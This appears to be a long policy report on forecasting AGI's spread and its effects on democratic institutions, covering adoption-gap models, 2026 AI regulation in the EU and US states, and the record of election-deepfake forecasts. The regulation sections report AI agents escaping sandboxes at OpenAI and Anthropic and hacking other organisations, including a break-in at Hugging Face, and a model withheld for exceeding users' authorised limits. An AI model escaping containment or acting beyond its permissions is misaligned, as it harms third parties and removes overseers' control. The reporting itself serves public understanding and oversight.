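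*The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes three stages of AI adoption. A firm "uses" AI if it applies it to at least one function, and "integrates" it once AI is part of recurring processes. Full transformation starts only when agents help prepare, carry out or check work under auditable rules and people can overrule them. The Census question measures only use. McKinsey's question about agents comes closer to measuring integration, though a manager may describe a project in one department as "scaling". Neither figure shows how many firms have reached the third stage.

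McKinsey's finding on profit could mean that agents do little good, but it also fits what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings costs before gains because firms must retrain people and redesign their work. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024, which is also consistent with either explanation. They also describe a METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when using AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much more capable, so the slowdown probably no longer holds, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether AI helps them.

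Revenue is stronger evidence of AI adoption than opinion is. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies' combined annualized revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Companies sometimes pay for software that nobody uses, but they rarely keep increasing that spending for long.

Another measure of spread is who could use a capability, whether or not they do. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If that lag held for AGI, a government or company that had it first could not count on being the only one with it for long. The estimate relies on benchmark scores. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, so a small campaign group would probably have to wait longer than three months or pay someone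 else to run it.

### How far governments have got

Nobody publishes a figure for governments comparable to the Census figure for firms. The closest American equivalent is a list of federal AI projects. Bullock and colleagues note that federal bodies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in July 2025 that the number at 11 selected agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI at those agencies rose from 32 to 282.

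These are counts of projects, some still in development. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours counts the same as a system that screens every visa application. Most projects in the 2023 list produced data, simplified it or helped officials make decisions. Bullock and colleagues found no agents that carried out varied and complex work on their own.

Access has grown faster than this. In December 2025 the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors. As with ChatGPT's weekly user count, we can infer little from this figure about how people use the models. But the launch shows that one part of a state can move far ahead of the others. If the armed forces have advanced AI and the courts do not, an average of the two would hide the difference that matters most for liberty.

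Governments also have reasons to hesitate. Narayanan says they must balance hasty adoption against excessive bureaucracy, and that this balance depends on whether people consider a government legitimate because it follows proper procedures or because it gets things done. An agency that rushes may wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits. If it spends five years on impact assessments, citizens who get instant answers from their bank may conclude that the government is useless.

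### Why the order matters

Bullock and colleagues argue that the order of adoption affects which side of the narrow corridor a country might leave by. It drifts towards the Absent Leviathan if private actors lead, and risks the Despotic Leviathan if public agencies lead and nothing restrains them.

AGI could affect a country's institutions differently depending on who has it first, even if the technology and its overall speed of spread are the same. If developers had AGI and a planning authority had only thirty human inspectors, the developers could submit thousands of detailed applications, appeal against every refusal and find every gap in the rules. The authority would have to approve most of the applications unread or stop functioning. If only the interior ministry had AGI, it could read all the correspondence it was able to intercept and find something to charge any opponent with, while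 the opponent's lawyer prepared the defence by hand.

Where the state starts out weak, however, a lead for public agencies may bring the country closer to the corridor's balance between state and society. A lead for private actors would strengthen society if it were shared by millions of citizens and small associations, but if two or three AI companies held it, it might strengthen only their owners.

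### A model with two curves

A simple model shows how the speed and the order of adoption work together. Suppose that private actors and public agencies each adopt AGI along a logistic curve with the same steepness k, and that their midpoints lie D years apart. The gap between them is largest halfway between the two midpoints. At that moment the leader's adoption is 1/(1 + e^(−kD/2)) and the follower's is 1/(1 + e^(kD/2)). Subtracting one from the other gives

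largest gap = tanh(kD/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as kD grows. For example, let half of private actors have adopted by 2032 and half of agencies by 2036, so that D is 4. If k is 1, then in 2034 about 88% of private actors have AGI and only 12% of agencies do, a gap of 76 percentage points. If k is 0.3, the largest gap is only 29 points.

| Steepness k | Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Largest gap if D = 2 | Largest gap if D = 4 | Largest gap if D = 8 |
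|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 46 points | 76 points | 96 points |
| 0.3 | 14.6 | 15 points | 29 points | 54 points |

The same delay is therefore much more dangerous when adoption is fast. But slower adoption spreads the same total imbalance over more years, because the gap summed over the whole transition depends only on D. With D at 4, the gap stays above 20 points for nearly seven years if k is 1 and for almost nine if k is 0.3. The smaller gap under slow adoption is probably easier to live with, because voters and courts have time to react before either side has a crushing advantage.

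Figures for today's AI give a rough estimate of k. A logistic curve through the two Census figures has a k of about 0.38, and one through McKinsey's figures for agents at large firms has a k of about 0.59. If D is 4, the largest gap would be 36 percentage points in the first case and 53 in the second. Two data points are very few for fitting a curve, and both surveys include shallow use. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) observes that few researchers have built formal models of how AI spreads, so we have little better to use.

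The date of arrival does not appear in the formula. If AGI arrived ten years later and both midpoints moved by ten years, the largest gap would come in 2044 and would be just as large. The date matters only if it changes D or k. It could well change D, because before AGI exists an agency can digitise its records, train its staff, agree contracts in advance and settle who is liable for mistakes. If this cut D from 4 years to 2, the largest gap at a k of 1 would fall from 76 points to 46. An agency that is very far behind gains less at first, as cutting D from 8 years to 6 lowers the gap only from 96 points to 91. A later arrival helps only if agencies use the extra time to prepare.

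If only the security services prepare for AGI, the state gets ahead of the rest of society instead of falling behind it. Courts, legislatures, newspapers and defence lawyers therefore need to prepare as well.

The model simplifies in several ways. It gives both sides equally steep adoption curves, although agencies would probably adopt more slowly even after starting, and it assumes that everyone eventually adopts, which legal limits on access could prevent. It treats adoption as all or nothing and counts every adopter equally, so one intelligence service with sole access to AGI has little effect on the result. It also ignores how the two sides affect each other. A government that falls behind can hire the companies that are ahead, and a frightened one can restrict them. Late adopters may get a better system than early ones did. Adoption may not follow a smooth curve, since *Toward a new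 AI winter?* argues that the spread of a technology through networks can produce chaotic booms and busts. Equal adoption also does not guarantee equal power, because a state that already has police, prisons and tax records can do things with AGI that a neighbourhood association cannot.

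## How does regulation of frontier AI affect the forecast?

The model of two adoption curves leaves out the law. Legislatures, regulators and AI companies set rules that can delay or speed up new models, decide who may use them, settle who pays for the harm they do, and determine how much governments know about them. Each of these can affect when AGI arrives or who adopts it first, so every forecast assumes something about the rules, even if the forecaster never states it. Many of the current rules are only months old.

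### Binding law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers to regulate frontier AI. Its AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

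The first serious test concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though officially it has only asked for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks.

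The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates evidence for the police, helps judges research the law or could influence an election. Most of these duties were due in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For liberal democracy, this delay may matter more than the new powers over models, because the postponed duties apply directly to courts, police and elections. The amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

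The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares three state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 starts at about the same time and adds independent audits.

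New York's law covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum. The New York law will probably influence companies that large more through publicity than through fines.

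### Voluntary promises

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the two sides agreed on deadlines (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but a company that misses them breaks no law. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date.

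Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company removed this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore doesn't require a pause when rivals are close behind, the situation in which a pledge to pause matters most.

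Companies keep other promises only in part. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

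### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. Neither measure is a statute, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the administration has no power to override state law this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

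Congress could override state AI laws, but so far it has declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that proposed a three-year freeze instead. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that it keep stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones.

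State laws still stand, but federal pressure can weaken them even if Congress passes no law. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act, but before any court had ruled.

### Speed and access

The clearest recent delays to frontier AI came from companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment. After a later pause, OpenAI resumed training in October and barred its frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised.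 Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), came out less than two months later.

These pauses lasted weeks, while forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by decades. A pause at one company may not delay arrival if a rival reaches AGI first. A legal pause could last much longer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would allow one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

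American controls on chip exports already limit computing power by law, though only abroad. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. In November the department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. If such controls work, they make it more likely that AGI arrives first in a democracy, but they don't protect that democracy from its own government.

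Rules can also speed up AI adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how much state laws slow adoption.

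At present, companies mostly decide who gets access to a dangerous capability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it let only a small group of testers use the model's full ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This can give defenders time to repair their systems before criminals attack them, but it also lets a private company choose which organisations get ahead, at least until open-weight models catch up. In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end a SpaceX coding tool's access to its models. It reversed this in December and included Astra in the new contract, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

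Some future models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a decision. If a company built AGI and kept it internal, AGI would have arrived without spreading, and only that company would be able to use it.

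### Liability and what governments know

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in the most serious of the summer's escapes. Two bills in Congress, one from Senators Hawley and Murphy and one from Representative Trahan, would let victims of such attacks sue the agents' developers and operators. Until one passes, victims have to rely on general law, such as negligence, and persuade a court that it covers software that acted without instructions.

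Liability rules also affect who adopts AGI first. If a benefits agency must compensate everyone whose payments its software wrongly stops, it will adopt AGI more slowly than private companies, and the gap between public and private adoption will widen. If the developer is liable instead, agencies face less risk, but the developer may charge them more or refuse to sell to them. If nobody is liable, adoption is fastest, but people who lose their benefits by mistake have no remedy, which would damage the rule of law even if the software were usually right.

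Governments also need to know what the models can do and what they have done. Companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says they have done so. Yet she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had no overall picture. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and Virkkunen said they sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

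New York's law covers models that stay inside a company. It will require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The companies will write these summaries themselves, though a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently. Better information would also improve forecasts, because the case for AGI arriving early depends heavily on data that companies choose to release.

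### Institutions that write the rules

A forecast can't treat regulation as an outside input, because AGI may change the legislatures, courts and agencies that write and apply the rules for AGI. For example, AI companies that grow rich could pay for election campaigns and win weaker rules, which would let them grow faster. An alarming accident could instead help elect politicians who slow the companies down.

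Accidents and elections changed the course of regulation in 2026. The escapes led to OpenAI's August pause, the EU's questions and the liability bills. Then the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trahan published her revised plan sixteen days after the election, and Lau and colleagues write that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Any law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

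Reversals can also happen within one party. In early 2026 a Utah bill would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it failed in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back. A forecast of Utah's rules made in March would have differed from one made in December, although the technology's effects on Utah had hardly changed.

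Governments and companies also put pressure on each other directly. In November Trump and his vice president urged Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned, and the board did so. Their administration decides how many chips Nvidia may sell to China.

Sarma and colleagues suggest making forecasts conditional by asking how the expected dates would change under different policies. This separates the effect of a rule from the chance that anyone adopts it. But a forecaster who wants a single forecast must still estimate that chance, which depends partly on how AI has affected politics by then.

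In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht worries that AGI will disrupt politics just when governments must decide what to do about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Millions of well-paid workers could lose their jobs and demand drastic measures. Countries without AGI might feel threatened enough to start a war, and slow-moving legislatures might not understand what they were voting on. His argument assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence. If the gap is a few months, there will be little time for any political reaction, good or bad. He also expected serious proposals on superintelligence to become politically viable only after AGI was in wide use. Members of Congress have already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not passed.

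### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any major new technology. While the technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the traffic and sprawling suburbs that cars would bring. By 1970 these effects were obvious, but people's homes and jobs depended on driving.

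The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's problem, control becomes harder as people come to depend on a technology. The evidence dilemma can arise before anyone depends on it, because each new model may make studies of the last one out of date.

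The best reason to act early is that laws take a long time to pass and take effect. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission had to wait another two years to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, nine months before it takes effect. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a legislature that waits for proof will start drafting only after that has happened. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to the advocacy outlet Common Dreams. Rules are also easier to pass early, while the companies they restrain are smaller.

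Critics answer that early rules protect the companies already ahead, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more revenue than a small one. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This objection is fair for broad AI laws but much weaker for New York's, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It applies more strongly to a pause on training, because whoever has the best model today would keep the lead if nobody could train a better one.

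Early rules can also target the wrong thing. A threshold of 10^26 calculations will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, while better methods may let a dangerous model stay below it. But the proposed three-year ban on state laws is also an early decision. Fiefia objects to it because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Legislators who lack the evidence to write good rules also can't know that none will be needed until 2029.

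Disclosure requirements avoid much of this dilemma because they produce the missing evidence and are fairly easy to change later, but they don't stop a dangerous model. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments prepare plans in advance and agree on what would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This shortens the delay between evidence and action. But the companies are best placed to measure how much AI research is automated, and they may be reluctant to report a figure that would bring new restrictions.

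## How can the affected variables be listed without knowing the date?

Many institutions work as they do because something is expensive, scarce or impossible. For example, a tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a $400 deposit seldom sues, because preparing the case would take several evenings and a lawyer would charge more than $400. Small-claims courts can handle their caseload partly because most such tenants give up. If software could prepare the case for a dollar, far more tenants would sue, and the courts would have to hear many more cases or find another way to settle them. This would be true whether the software arrived in 2028 or in 2050.

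Bullock and colleagues use the same reasoning for each item on their list. An institution depends on some activity requiring at least a certain amount of effort or money. A system that meets the definition of AGI can do the activity. Once people use such systems, the activity becomes easier or less expensive, and the institution has to cope with much more of it. None of these steps depends on when AGI arrives, so the list can be drawn up even if forecasters disagree by decades about the date.

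Bullock and colleagues introduce their list by noting that many forecasters now expect AGI within years rather than decades or centuries. Those forecasts are a good reason to draw up the list now, but the inference behind the list would be just as sound if everyone expected AGI in 2090.

The date still matters in one way, because the institution must depend on the same cost when AGI arrives. By 2050 a country might have replaced lawsuits over deposits with an insurance scheme. Or weaker AI might already have made claims almost free, and then AGI would change little. The later AGI arrives, the more often someone will need to revise the list.

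### A reconstructed selection rule

Bullock and colleagues do not explain how they chose their six variables. The following rule, illustrated with the small-claims court, is a reconstruction that fits most of what they wrote.

1. Name what the institution depends on. The court depends on most people with small grievances staying away.
2. Ask whether AGI's capabilities change it. Preparing a claim means reading a contract, gathering receipts and filling in forms, and a system as good as an expert paralegal could do all of this.
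3. Check that the claim does not need a date. "More tenants will sue once AGI is in wide use" passes. "AI will swamp the courts by 2029" fails, because it is also a forecast of arrival and diffusion.
4. Leave the direction of effect open where rival parties gain the same tool. Landlords could use AGI to write better defences, and judges could use it to get through the files faster.
5. Name something people could observe, such as the number of claims per thousand residents or the average wait for a hearing.

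Monitoring and compliance costs fit this rule exactly. Coordination, legibility and scalability fit fairly well, since each depends on how much human work it takes to organise, record or process something. The last two entries, privacy-enhancing technologies and identity verification, fit badly as Bullock and colleagues name them. The first are tools that people might use against cheaper surveillance, and the second is a job that institutions do. The underlying variables are the cost of keeping information private and the cost of impersonating someone. Researchers could measure what it costs to impersonate a bank customer, whereas "AGI will affect identity verification" is too vague to check.

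Bullock and colleagues do the least work on naming observables. They illustrate their variables with existing technologies such as self-driving cars and electronic payments, rather than with measurements that would show whether a variable had changed.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim this method allows is that a variable will change, for instance that preparing a lawsuit will become much cheaper. A stronger claim says whether the change will help or harm an institution, for instance that cheaper lawsuits will weaken the courts. The strongest claim is that the institution will fail, so that people can no longer use the courts to settle small disputes.

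Confidence should fall quickly from the claim that AGI will change a variable, to the claim that the change will be harmful, to the claim that an institution will fail as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that AGI makes lawsuits much cheaper, a 50% chance that much cheaper lawsuits would harm the courts overall, and a 20% chance that this harm would make the courts fail. The chance that the courts fail in this way is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%.

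The claims also need different evidence. Predicting that lawsuits will become cheaper requires knowing only what AGI can do and roughly what it costs to run. Predicting the direction of effect also requires knowing whether tenants, landlords or judges get AGI first, and under what rules. Predicting failure requires knowing how people will respond, since a legislature could hire more judges, raise the filing fee or ban automated claims.

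Bullock and colleagues' reasoning supports only the weakest claim, because for most of their variables they describe one way AGI could strengthen a free society and another way AGI could weaken it.

### Printing, factories and the internet

One way to test the method is to ask whether someone who understood what an older technology did when it was new, but not how fast it would spread, could have picked out the institutional variable it changed.

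Before printing, clerks copied every record and decree by hand. Someone who saw a printing press in the 1460s could have predicted that copying would become cheap and that this would change governments, which rely on records. In Bullock and colleagues' brief history, printing helped governments keep administrative records just as a growing merchant class wanted them to enforce contracts and property rights. This laid the groundwork for more centralised states, so an early observer might have concluded that printing favours rulers. But Bullock and colleagues add that after Europe's wars of religion, centralisation created the conditions for constitutional limits on rulers, such as those that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The change in record-keeping was therefore predictable two centuries before its effect on liberty became clear. Because merchants' demands also played a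 part, it is hard to say how much printing caused by itself.

Factories are a better-documented case. Industrial jobs may have made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. In *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), a preprint, van Noort tests whether this makes democracy more likely, using data on manufacturing employment in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. All the highly developed countries in the West and East Asia became democracies when about 25% of their workforce was in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy, and the link between industry and democracy remains strong after allowing for income and inequality. The word "eventually" weakens the finding about the 25% level, since a dictatorship above it could still become a democracy later.

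In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) tested whether organised workers bring about democracy. They recorded the social make-up of opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. The link between industrial workers' campaigns and democratisation was very robust, while the evidence on middle-class campaigns was mixed. So even the direction of factories' effect on democracy was fairly predictable on average, though states sometimes retaliated. Bullock and colleagues mention the US government's prosecution of the editors of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine, for conspiring to obstruct conscription.

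Factory employment has since fallen from a peak of about 27% of the American workforce to below 10%, according to CIPE's *Is Deindustrialization a Threat to Democracy?* The article relays the economist Dani Rodrik's worry that poorer countries are losing their industry too early for democracy to develop. Yet the United States still holds competitive elections after losing most of its factory jobs. An institution can survive the loss of a condition that helped to create it, so there is good reason to be cautious about predicting that any institution will fail.

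Protest movements once needed offices, leaders and printed leaflets, all of which the police could seize. In the 1990s someone could have predicted that the internet would make it easier for strangers to organise. Observers have attributed both the Arab Spring and the rise of Western populism to the internet, and both fit this prediction. The direction of the effect was much harder to foresee. The internet seems to have helped people organise against autocrats and also against established parties in democracies. Easier protest did not guarantee freer government. Egyptians brought down a president in 2011, and two years later the army removed his elected successor.

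The method would have identified the right variable in all three cases, but this is an easy test because Bullock and colleagues chose the cases knowing how they turned out. A harder test needs a forecast published before the event.

### The deepfake forecasts

Many people published forecasts that AI could disrupt the 2024 elections. Raina notes in *Year of elections* (2024) that the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report for that year ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest short-term risks. The Forum warned that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilise societies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) quotes an Associated Press analysis that AI could transform American elections "and perhaps threaten democracy itself".

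The reasoning behind the forecast was similar to the rule above. Voters trust recordings of candidates because convincing fakes have been hard to make, and AI makes them easy to produce. But the forecast also included a date and, in its more dramatic versions, the failure of an institution.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who also argue that AI is a normal technology, examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Their study, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In California, for example, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than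 a few hundred dollars.

Other counts support the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a German Marshall Fund list of 133 election deepfakes, compiled since September 2023. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", deceptive material made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American election. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that many viral fakes were genuine recordings deceptively edited without AI.

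In the best-known American case, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Regulators fined the person responsible $6 million. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the forecasters went wrong at the first step of the rule, because they misidentified what elections depend on. Fakes were never expensive to make, and people who wanted false stories about the other side already had plenty. The difficult tasks are getting a fake in front of people and persuading those who do not already agree with it, and AI made neither much easier.

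*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The difference matters for forecasting because restraint based on these risks could disappear quickly if voters stopped minding AI or courts stopped punishing its use.

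The counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, so they may miss the most convincing ones, and they cannot measure how many votes a fake changed. Kapoor and Narayanan were also checking their own forecast, since they had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. They add that their argument about demand may apply best to close, polarised races in which both parties already reach most voters.

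### The forecast moves to 2026

Warnings about AI's effect on elections continued after 2024. The R Street Institute's *AI and elections* accepted that AI had done far less than people feared, but suggested that its harm could fully appear in 2026. In Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), an expert called the effects so far only "the tip of the iceberg". A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and repeated the warning.

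This time campaigns did use AI on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, published running totals of ads made at least partly with AI. Its early figures for 2026 are in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and later ones are in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

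| Period of the count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | not given | about $50,000 |
| 2026 cycle, to May | 33 | about $20 million |
| 2026 cycle, to early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 2026 cycle, to 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| 2026 cycle, to the last weekend before the vote | close to 300 | over $187 million |

Spending in 2026 was therefore more than 3,700 times the figure for 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project considers its totals an undercount, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used it. The totals include any ad known to use AI, whether or not it deceives anyone.

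Lower costs were one reason for the growth. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, according to a third-hand report in IBTimes UK. Attitudes may also have changed. A November 2025 study found that campaigns were wary of AI because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public, but PolitiFact, which cited the study in June, saw signs that this caution was fading.

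NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. One AI video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. Both men won. Foreign operations seem to have done no better. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

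The weakest version of the forecast was right, since realistic scenes became much cheaper to make and campaigns made far more of them. The strongest version failed for a second time. We still do not know how the ads affected the vote, because polls had predicted a Democratic victory anyway and nobody has measured how the results would have differed without the ads. NHPR bases its headline on strategists' judgement and voters' impressions, and neither group can observe that difference.

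Fakes could also do harm that would not appear in election results. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the slow loss of trust in institutions is the bigger threat. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. If Ahmed is right, forecasters should have watched how often people reject genuine recordings, which surveys could track from year to year.

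### Can such a list be wrong?

Brendan Steinhauser, one of the strategists NHPR interviewed, already expects that by 2028 nobody will be able to tell an AI ad from a traditional one. Critics can fairly object that a forecast can never be proved wrong if it moves to the next election each time it fails. A list with no dates may seem even harder to prove wrong. Bullock and colleagues call theirs "non-exhaustive", so an omission doesn't count against them, and for most variables they don't say which direction the effect will take.

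Forecasters can answer this objection by tying each claim to a condition instead of a date. For instance, they could predict that once half of all tenants use AI that can prepare a lawsuit, small claims per thousand residents will rise by at least 50% within three years. They don't need to know when tenants will reach that level of use, and the prediction is wrong if the number of claims then stays flat. They can also predict only the direction of an effect. For example, if courts adopt AGI at least two years later than the people who sue in them, waiting times should rise.

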